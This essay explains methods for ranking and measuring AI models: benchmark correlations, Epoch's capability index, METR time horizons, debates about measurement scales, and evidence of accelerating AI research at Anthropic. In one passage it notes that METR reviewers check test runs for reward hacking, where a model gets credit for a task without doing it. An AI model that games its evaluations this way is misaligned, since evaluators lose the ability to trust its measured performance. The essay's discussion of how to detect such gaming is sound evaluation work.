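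That success may not help much in ranking the strongest models. A program can predict well overall because most models pass easy questions and fail hard ones, yet be unable to predict which of two leading models will do better. The ratings may also be least reliable for questions that the rating model can't answer. Although the scales need not have a ceiling, a set of questions does, so a model that succeeds on nearly all of them gets only a lower limit for its ability.

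A profile also doesn't show which model is better overall unless one model scores at least as high as the other on every scale. Otherwise someone has to decide how much weight to give each scale.

### Why a broad lead is still informative

Desai and colleagues also found good evidence that capability scores are informative. Rankings from tests of different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as rankings from tests of the same ability. This is bad news for anyone who wants a pure measure of reasoning, but it means that a model that does well on several capability tests will probably do well on others. (The pooled scales that combine many benchmarks into one number rely on this.)

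Desai and colleagues checked the result with individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the answers and tried to predict whether each was correct, first with a single ability level for each model and then with a separate level for each benchmark. They measured accuracy by the chance that a correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than an incorrect one. Using two levels raised that chance by only about one percentage point for pairs of one knowledge test and one reasoning test, and by slightly more for pairs of reasoning tests. Knowledge and reasoning were therefore no easier to tell apart than two tests of reasoning. The patterns were similar when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

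The pattern did not extend to safety. Models that scored higher on refusing harmful requests tended to score lower on answering harmless ones, and different bias tests often ranked models very differently. A lead on capability tests is therefore weak evidence about a model's safety.

A lead across many tests also protects against some of the failures described above. If A beats B on every test in an index, no choice of weights can put B first. If the tests differ in their format, marking and source of questions, a single leaked answer key or weak automatic check can't explain the whole lead. Ulurmak and Kurban reviewed 373 studies and concluded that benchmark scores remain useful evidence if readers consider validity, contamination and test conditions.

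But the models that Desai and colleagues tested ranged from half a billion adjustable numbers (*parameters*) to 685 billion. Large differences in general ability make rankings on different tests agree, and the leading models differ much less. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.8 across all models because the variance in general ability is four times the variance in the strengths specific to each test. If the leading models are only a quarter as spread out in general ability, its variance falls to a sixteenth, which is 0.25 times the variance in specific strengths. The correlation among the leading models is then 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 0.2, and the leader on one test will often not lead on the other.

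## Putting models and tests on one scale

A lead across many tests is better evidence than a lead on one, but two models have rarely taken all the same tests. Developers stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it, and hardly anyone runs a 2023 model on 2026 tests. Simple averages don't allow a fair comparison, because a strong model that took only hard tests can have a lower average than a weak one that took easy tests. Researchers deal with this by estimating model capability and test difficulty at the same time.

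### Linking tests through the models they share

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe such a method, and Epoch AI uses it for a public ranking, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). It works rather like chess ratings, which can put players and puzzles on the same scale. Each model gets one number, for capability, and each benchmark gets two, for difficulty and slope. The equation is the logistic curve from item response theory, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

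score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope, α, measures how quickly scores on the benchmark rise with capability. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose one model scores 88% and another 27% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. The first model's capability is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, since σ(2) is 0.88, and the second model's is 1 unit below it, since σ(−1) is 0.27. The models are therefore 3 units apart. On a benchmark with a slope of 3, the same scores would put them only 1 unit apart.

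We now add a harder benchmark, also with a slope of 1, and a newer model tested only on that benchmark. We call the models X, Y and Z, from oldest to newest, and set the easy benchmark's difficulty at 0.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 27% | not tested | −1 |
| Y | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Z | not tested | 88% | 5 |

Y took both tests, so it links them. It scored 27% on the hard benchmark, which puts that benchmark 1 unit above Y's capability, at 3. Z scored 88% on the hard benchmark, which puts Z 2 units higher still, at 5. X and Z are therefore 6 units apart, although they took no test in common. Giving both models either benchmark would not have measured the gap very well, because the equation predicts that Z would score 99.3% on the easy one and X would score 1.8% on the hard one. Near those extremes, a small error in the score makes a large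 difference to the capability estimate.

The link between the two benchmarks in this example depends entirely on Y. If Y's developer had tuned Y for the hard benchmark and raised its score from 27% to 50%, the benchmark would look 1 unit easier. Z's estimated capability would then fall from 5 to 4, even though Z's answers were the same. Testing more models on both benchmarks reduces how much any one model can distort the link.

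### How Epoch AI fits its index

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to around 200 models and 40 benchmarks, using models released up to November 2025. A complete table of results would contain about 8,000 scores, but the method estimates only about 280 numbers, one for each model and two for each benchmark. Most of the table can therefore be empty, as long as shared models connect the tests. A computer finds the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the published ones, ignoring missing scores. The index is cheap to produce because nobody has to run new tests.

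Skipping missing results does no harm if the gaps are unrelated to how well the model would have scored. But if a developer publishes only the results that flatter its model, the fit will overestimate that model's capability. The newest models, which are usually the ones readers want to rank, also have few results at first, so their estimates are likely to be less certain than those of older models. Ho and colleagues add that estimates can vary with how each model was tested.

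The scores alone cannot determine the scale's zero or the size of its units. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. So does multiplying every capability and difficulty by 10 and dividing every slope by 10. Someone has to choose two reference points, as Celsius did with freezing and boiling water. When Epoch AI launched the index in 2025, it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues use a different scale with much larger units. On that scale, the best models improved by an average of 0.6 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

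At that pace, the best score on a benchmark with a slope of 1 would take five years to climb from 27% to 88%. The same climb would take one year on a benchmark with a slope of 5.

A benchmark separates the leading models less well as their scores approach 100%. Suppose two models differ by 0.05 units, or one month of average progress, and take a 500-question benchmark with a slope of 5. If they score around 50%, their expected scores will be about 6 points apart. The standard error of the difference is 3.2 points, so a typical result would only just pass the usual significance test. If they score around 98%, the expected difference is half a point, which is smaller than its standard error of 0.9 points. A nearly saturated benchmark therefore has little influence on how the index orders the best models, which is an advantage over a plain average.

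Error in a model's score comes partly from luck in its answers and partly because the model may do better on some benchmarks than its overall capability would predict. An analyst can estimate both kinds of error with a *bootstrap*, which involves drawing a random set of benchmarks from the original list, allowing repeats, then fitting the index again, and doing this many times. If two models keep swapping places from one fit to the next, the index cannot reliably rank one above the other.

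A bootstrap would not reveal errors that affect every draw. For instance, the equation assumes that scores can range from 0 to 100%, but guessing alone earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options per question, and faulty questions may limit the top score to 93%. On a benchmark with that limit and a slope of 1, a model that makes no mistakes appears to be only 2.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, however capable it is. Harder benchmarks are needed to distinguish it from its rivals.

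Ho and colleagues' 2025 index placed GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro near the top, which matched the researchers' own experience with the models. That is reassuring about the broad order, but it would be hard to confirm from experience which of two very similar models is better.

### Whether one number is enough

The index assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability, much as IQ tests assume a common factor behind different mental skills. Ho and colleagues call this over-simplified, but there is good evidence that it works for predicting results across a wide range of models. Desai and colleagues, for example, predicted individual answers almost as well with one ability level per model as with two.

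A comparison between the ECI and METR's ratings, which cover only software and similar tasks, also supports a general factor. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that, among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five ECI points goes with a doubling of the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. This suggests that skill at software is tied to other abilities, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two measures that have both risen for years will be closely correlated, whatever causes the rise.

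The two measures can give different impressions of the same model at the top of the range. In May 2026, METR's estimated horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was so long that it alarmed many people. Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model was not far off the existing trend on the ECI. A model can be further ahead in software than in general, and a single number doesn't show this difference.

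METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated account of its results, also reports uneven abilities. METR found that the length of tasks models can handle has grown at similar rates in several fields but differs greatly between them. It expects these lengths to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

Uneven abilities matter most among the current leaders, whose general capability differs little. Suppose model P's capability is 5.2 on coding tests and 4.8 on maths tests, and model Q's is 5.0 on both. If an index used equal numbers of similar coding and maths tests, the two would tie. But P would rank above Q if only P's coding results had been published, and below Q if only its maths results had been. The equation does not correct for this, because it treats both kinds of test as measures of the same ability.

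### Human time as a measure of difficulty

A score of 150 on the ECI has no meaning outside the index. METR uses much the same equation but measures the difficulty of a task by the time it takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the *50% time horizon*, which is the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. The equation is

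P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

where t is the human completion time of the task and h is the model's horizon. With logarithms to base 2, log h − log t counts how many times t must double to reach h, and α is how steeply the chance of success falls with each doubling. The logarithm of the horizon takes the place of capability in the ECI equation, and the logarithm of human time takes the place of difficulty. When t equals h, the difference is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

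A model might, for example, have a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.7. Claude Mythos Preview's horizons of roughly 16 hours at 50% success and 4 hours at 80% imply about the same slope.

| Human time for the task | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

The horizon measures how long tasks take humans, though people often think it means how long a model can work on its own. METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

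### From timed people to a horizon

METR's tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each one is self-contained, and a program marks the result. To time a task, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and work as fast as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the typical number of attempts at about four per task.

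METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which reduces the effect of one very slow person compared with an ordinary average. For two attempts, this is the square root of the product of their times, so one hour and four hours give two hours. For the 29% of tasks without a usable measurement, METR relies on an expert's estimate.

To test a model, METR first tries different harnesses on a small set of practice tasks and fixes any faults that would make the model fail for irrelevant reasons. It then runs the model six times on each task in the main set, more than a thousand runs in all. Reviewers check whether the model had a large enough token budget and look for *reward hacking*, getting credit for a task without doing it. The process usually takes one or two weeks.

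Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. The tasks fall into 79 families of related problems, and METR gives tasks in large families less weight so that no family dominates. The horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

A 50% chance in this sense is an average over tasks, and a model can succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR's first estimate of GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. All of a model's runs on a task had the same result 83% of the time, whereas a curve based on human time alone predicts about 60%.

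The time a task takes humans therefore leaves out much of what makes it hard for a particular model. Running the same task repeatedly adds little, so METR needs more tasks to measure a time horizon more precisely, and long tasks are the hardest to get.

### Where the tasks run out

In version 1.1 of its task set, METR raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the others. The extra tasks still narrowed the range of uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.5, and the top of that range fell from 4.4 times METR's estimate for the model to 2.3 times.

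The new version also provides a rough check on how much the results depend on the choice of tasks.

| Model | Horizon in version 1.0 (minutes) | Horizon in version 1.1 (minutes) | Range in version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 58–170 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
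| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, but the order of the seven models stayed the same. This supports the ranking more than the distances between models. However, the two versions of the test share many tasks, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

The ranges of neighbouring models overlap a great deal, but the models attempted the same tasks, so deciding whether GPT-5 is really behind Claude Opus 4.5 would require a paired comparison.

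Test suites have too few tasks near the level of the most capable models to measure those models precisely. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a range of roughly 5 to 66 hours. A simplified calculation shows how the shortage of long tasks accounts for much of that uncertainty. If all 31 long tasks took exactly 12 hours and the model solved half of them, its true success rate on such tasks could easily be anywhere from 32% to 68%. With a slope of 0.7, that would put its horizon between 6 and 25 hours. The many shorter tasks add little information about the horizon because the model is almost certain to solve them.

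METR's range is wider than this, mainly at the upper end. The calculation assumes the slope is known, but METR has to estimate it from the same results, and tasks from the same family are not fully independent. METR's bootstrap resamples task families, tasks and runs. In some resamples the model solves nearly all the long tasks, so the curve crosses 50% at a length far beyond the longest task in the set.

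Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the benchmark was nearly saturated and could hardly distinguish levels of capability in that range. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. A model with an estimate of 30 hours could therefore be less capable than one with an estimate of 20 hours.

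### How more successes can lower the estimate

METR's original method fits a separate slope for each model. As a result, at the top of the range, a model's estimated horizon may go down rather than up if an evaluator counts its failures on some short tasks as successes, perhaps because the tasks were faulty.

Suppose a model attempts equal numbers of 15-minute and eight-hour tasks, and solves 90% of the short ones and 60% of the long ones. The fitted curve has to pass through both points, so it falls gently between them. If it continues to fall at the same rate, it reaches 50% at 17.5 hours. Now suppose the evaluator corrects the marking, and success on the short tasks rises to 99%.

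| Success on 15-minute tasks | Success on 8-hour tasks | Slope | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 0.36 | 17.5 hours |
| 99% | 60% | 0.84 | 11.2 hours |

The curve now starts higher and has to fall more steeply to reach 60% at eight hours. It keeps falling at the steeper rate after that and reaches 50% sooner, so the model's horizon is shorter even though its results are better.

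The effect depends on the horizon being longer than most of the tasks. If the model solved only 40% of the eight-hour tasks, the same correction would raise its horizon from 4.7 hours to 6.0. So the problem affects the strongest models most and could put two of them in the wrong order. A model that never fails an easy task could rank below one that is equally good at long tasks but sometimes makes careless mistakes on short ones.

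One remedy is to use the same slope for every model. An extra success can then only raise a model's horizon, apart from a slight effect on the common slope. METR has tried this in a research note. Nguyen and Fithian found that, on 11 of their 12 measures, a common slope predicts results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's original method does.

### Doubts about the human times

METR times only successful attempts, but people who gave up or got the task wrong would probably have needed longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR, however, believes its times are too long, because the people it hires are new to each task, like freelancers or employees in their first week. An employee who already knew the project would finish sooner.

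If the human times for all tasks are too long or too short by the same factor, every model's horizon changes by that factor and the models' order stays the same. ErnestScribbler estimates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exactly known, widens the ranges by 14%.

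An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned better programmers to the harder tasks. If METR did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and the best models' horizons are too low relative to other models'. The ranking would probably not change in this case either, but the gaps between models would be wrong.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample of its own peers. The qualifications METR lists for them answer any doubt about their competence, but the sample is still small. Each task had an average of four attempts, including unsuccessful ones, which is very little evidence about any one task.

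In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into the tasks, one of which took experts almost 24 hours on average. But he makes a more basic objection, that measuring a task's difficulty by how long people need is a flawed premise. A task may take a person a long time only because it involves a lot of typing, and a short one may depend on an idea that models rarely have.

Comparing how long tasks take humans with how hard the tasks are for models can test how far this matters. Nguyen and Fithian did this for all 228 tasks. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but it was almost useless between 2 and 30 minutes because those tasks were about equally hard for the models whatever their length. In other fields, the relationship can be weak at every length. METR researchers found a low correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos, and another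 group found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian also produced the best evidence that METR's ranking does not depend heavily on the human times. Their statistical model gives each AI system an ability score, as the ECI does, and then converts that score into hours and minutes. After rescaling, the ability scores were almost identical to METR's horizons. So a critic who rejects human time as a measure of difficulty can still accept METR's order for these models, at least on software tasks.

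### Doubts about the success rate and the tasks

A success rate of 50% is too low for most practical purposes. Marcus argues that METR's tasks were not really too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, since the model would have plenty of room to improve if METR required a success rate of 80 or 95%. METR replies that measuring a horizon at 99% would take many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It already publishes horizons at 80%, which have grown at a similar rate to those at 50%.

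An 80% horizon is more useful to someone who needs reliable work, but it helps less with ranking models. If all models have the same slope, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon (a quarter, with a slope of 0.7), so the ranking and the relative uncertainty stay the same. If each model has its own slope, the ranking can change, but the evaluator needs enough results to estimate each slope well. Changing the threshold does not supply the missing long tasks in either case.

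Witkin's other main complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic, and he quotes METR's own list of differences from real work. A program can score every task, which leaves little room for judgement. The model does not deal with other agents, seldom has to conserve a limited resource, and its mistakes rarely have serious consequences. METR accepts these points and says that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. It therefore warns against concluding that a model with an eight-hour horizon can do a day of someone's job.

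Data from inside AI companies suggest the difference is large. After allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools, Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons he derives from the models' ECI scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

Some of this gap depends on whose working time is measured. METR's times are for a skilled outsider, and Naam reports an estimate that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Even that would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. The comparison also uses horizons extrapolated from another index, not measured by METR, so an error in the extrapolation would affect it. Still, the gap is a strong reason not to read a horizon as the length of real task that a model can handle.

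For ranking, it matters most whether models that do better on clean tasks also do better on messy ones. The company data are not enough to tell, because each company mostly reports on its own models.

### What METR has tried since

METR has responded partly by looking for measures other than pass or fail. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one such measure, the *expenditure horizon*, which METR introduced in July 2026. It compares what an AI agent and a person would each need to spend to make the same improvement. The agent is usually cheaper for small improvements and the person for large ones, and the expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two cost the same. Because an improvement can always be larger, this measure has no obvious ceiling.

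The first trial used a public contest in which people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. It let six models spend up to $10,000 per run. Claude Opus 4.8 improved the speed by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The results separated newer models from older ones, but they came from only one task, and METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

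METR has also used a pooled index. Its investigation of research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, measured the company's progress with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Later that month METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones. Some of the models' abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

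In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Such tasks address part of Witkin's criticism because a program cannot mark them, but they also make it harder to place models on a single scale. Verdicts such as "borderline above the bar" sort models into a few broad groups, so two leading models may well fall into the same one. Human marking is slow, and markers disagree, as the maintainers did when METR asked them to review code. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

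## Whether the numbers show how much better one model is

A pooled index or a time horizon can rank two models correctly without showing how far apart they are. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before. Comparing rates of improvement in this way requires an interval scale, on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability.

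Lewis argues that AI capability has no scale that measures how much better one model is than another. If scores show only the order of the models, then stretching parts of the scale fits the evidence equally well, as long as the order stays the same. But stretching the scale changes how large or fast progress appears, so the scores alone cannot establish either.

### One set of results, three rates of progress

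Suppose three models, released a year apart, have time horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours.

| Scale | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in hours | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Number of doublings (logarithm to base 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pieces in an eight-hour project | 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 fewer | 2 fewer |

In the first row, the second improvement is twice as large as the first. In the second row the two are equal, and in the third the second improvement is half as large. The last row shows how many pieces a manager would have to split an eight-hour project into if no piece could be longer than the model's horizon, so the first improvement was worth more to that manager than the second.

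Hours are a ratio scale for the length of a task, but people dispute whether capability rises in proportion to them. Lewis gives an example that makes this hard to believe. He puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.6 at 719. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than 293, so if capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have been a bigger advance than all the progress before it. Measured in doublings, the gain was 1.3, compared with more than six between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. The horizon of Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but Lewis finds that the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 has the same odd implication, and METR measured those two models more precisely.

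He thinks the logarithm is closer to what people mean by capability, because the time a person takes tends to grow exponentially as tasks get harder, and a less able person tends to need some constant multiple of a more able person's time. If he is right, a model whose ability rises steadily will have an exponentially growing horizon. Someone who pays for work by the hour could still reasonably prefer to measure in hours.

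If one gain starts lower and ends higher than another, it is larger on every scale that keeps the scores in the same order. On Epoch AI's published ECI scores, Anthropic's models went from 130 in June 2024 to 149.9 in November 2025, a period of 17 months. OpenAI's went from 128.9 in August 2024 to 150 in August 2025, a period of 12 months. OpenAI's models therefore covered Anthropic's whole range, and slightly more, in less time. Errors of several points in the scores could still overturn this conclusion.

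### How the assumed curve sets the distances

The ECI's equation gives each model a position on a line as well as a rank, but the distances along that line depend on the logistic curve. Epoch AI chose that curve in advance, as most users of item response theory do.

Suppose three models score 50%, 88% and 99.3% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. The logistic curve puts them 2 and then 3 units apart, so the second step is 50% larger than the first. Another standard curve, based on the normal distribution, makes the steps nearly equal, at 1.2 and 1.3 units. The two curves have such similar shapes that ordinary test results rarely show which is right.

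Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly small problem for the overall picture. He found a correlation of about 0.97 between models' ECI scores and their ranks, so a graph of progress looks much the same with either. The correlation is not very reassuring about the distances between scores, because ranks would be a very poor measure of progress. A developer could seem to speed up just by releasing ten small updates instead of one large one.

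Even if the curve is right, chance error makes the distances between models uncertain. In a table from late 2025, Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. GPT-5's score is defined as 150, so Gemini's lead could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 8.4 points.

### How joining two tests can look like acceleration

A larger distortion can arise when researchers join an easier test to a harder one. Suppose five models come out a year apart, each 2 units more capable than the last. The easy test has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 0.5, and the hard test has a difficulty of 4 and a slope of 1. An analyst who does not know these values assumes that both slopes are 1.

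| Year | True capability | Easy test | Hard test | Analyst's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 27% | not tested | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | not tested | 50% | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | not tested | 88% | 5 |

The estimates rise by 1 unit a year until year 3 and by 2 units a year after that. The models improved at the same pace throughout, but that pace seems to have doubled only because the hard test separates models more sharply than the easy one.

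Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR's original task set combined three parts. They range from 66 single-step tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds to research problems that most experts need a full day to make progress on. Lewis notes that the short tasks make up about the easiest quarter of the set, and that the share of tasks solved starts rising faster at about the point where models had solved a quarter of the set.

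Longer tasks should separate models more sharply, because small differences in reliability at each step compound. If a task needs 50 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish it 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish it 61% of the time.

The ECI estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, which should prevent the mistake in the example if enough models take both tests. If the year 4 model had also taken the easy test, it would have scored 88%. Comparing its results with the year 3 model's would then show that the hard test is twice as steep as the easy one. But this correction assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, which is only roughly true of real benchmarks.

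Lewis suspects that some of the acceleration in the ECI in 2024 has this cause. Many new benchmarks of maths, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around when developers began to train models to reason at length. The slopes of these new benchmarks are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones. He calls the evidence far from conclusive, and a real improvement in reasoning would also show up most clearly on tests of reasoning.

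### Michell's objection and the reply from Rasch models

Psychologists have argued about this problem for decades. Joel Michell holds that researchers have to find out whether traits such as intelligence are quantities at all. Length is a quantity because lengths add up, as when two planks are laid end to end. Traits that can be ranked do not necessarily add up in this way. Michell complains that psychometricians assume ability is a quantity, build the assumption into their models and then treat the resulting numbers as measurements. If AI researchers are making the same assumption about capability, the question of how much better one model is than another may have no answer, even in principle.

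Researchers can find evidence that an attribute is a quantity without adding amounts of it together. In 1964, Duncan Luce and John Tukey published a theory of *conjoint measurement*, which derives distances from how two factors trade off against each other. For AI, the two factors would be the model and the task.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | 27% |
| Model Y | 73% | 50% |
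| Model Z | 88% | 73% |

Model X does as well on easy tasks as model Y does on hard ones, so replacing X with Y exactly offsets the extra difficulty of the hard tasks. Model Y does as well on easy tasks as model Z does on hard ones, so replacing Y with Z offsets the same extra difficulty. The gain in capability from X to Y is therefore equal to the gain from Y to Z.

This argument uses only the fact that some percentages match. It doesn't depend on whether the gap between 50% and 73% is the same size as the gap between 73% and 88%, so stretching the percentages would not affect it. If such matches agreed with one another across many models and tasks, the scores would be evidence of more than how the models rank, and Lewis's argument would lose one of its premises.

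They do agree when the results fit a *Rasch model*, the simplest version of item response theory, in which all items have the same slope. An extra unit of ability then multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on every item, easy or hard.

AI benchmarks do not fit this model, which is why the ECI needs a slope for each one. When slopes differ, the size of the step from X to Y depends on which tasks the analyst uses to measure it. Lewis accepts that someone might, with a lot of work, build a set of benchmarks with equal slopes. But he thinks the resulting interval scale would measure the odds of answering maths questions correctly, not mathematical ability, and equal steps in those odds need not be equal steps in ability.

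I find this reply more convincing against broad claims than narrow ones.

A developer whose product answers maths questions may want to know exactly those odds, but without a further argument, the odds don't show how close a model is to doing original mathematics.

Michell has also pointed out that the distances in a Rasch model depend on inconsistency. If every AI model always solved the tasks below its level and always failed the ones above it, every entry in the table would be 0% or 100%, and only the order would remain. This is odd because reducing random error should improve a measurement, but here it would eliminate the distances.

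### Anthropic's pace since October 2025

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good test of these arguments because its main public evidence is a change of slope. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and measured the company's progress on AECI, its internal version of the ECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's method, says AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

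METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. The data included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these models raised the estimate from about 1.7.

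The claim that progress has accelerated assumes that a point gained in 2026 represents as much improvement as a point gained in 2024. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before that. If each point above the October 2025 level represented only about half as much improvement as an earlier point, the same scores would show no acceleration. The confidence interval doesn't account for this possibility because it is calculated as if every point represented the same amount of improvement.

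METR says it may also have overestimated the speed-up because AECI concentrates on tasks with answers that can be checked, and because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

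The shape of the trend is also open to dispute. dprkay fit the scores quite well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, along with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Anthropic's earlier figures are consistent with a jump, since Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the previous trend, or about five months ahead of it, while the later but less capable Claude Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above. A jump and a lasting change of pace can produce similar scores over one year but lead to very different forecasts for the next.

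A stretched scale probably does not explain the whole change. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that the public ECI shows a similar bend for Anthropic in late 2025. OpenAI's trend also became about twice as steep, but that happened in 2024, and the trend has been roughly straight since. OpenAI's models reached 150 before Anthropic's did, so if points above 150 were simply easier to gain, OpenAI's trend should have steepened there too. The data are sparse, but they suggest that something changed at Anthropic and not only in the scale.

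nostalgebraist suspects that the change was large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which may have paid off later at Anthropic than at OpenAI. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 but attributes most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives its best guess as about 80%. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

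One piece of evidence that METR could publish comes from informal polls and interviews of Anthropic's staff. Those who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that doubling the rate of progress would require a labour speed-up of about that size. Some progress comes from training compute, which has not sped up, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because researchers use up the easiest improvements sooner.

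The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker support than it looks. METR warns that the staff's estimates are hard to interpret, and Cotra stresses that her figure is very uncertain. She also starts her calculation from the doubling, so she assumes that twice as many AECI points a year means twice as much progress.

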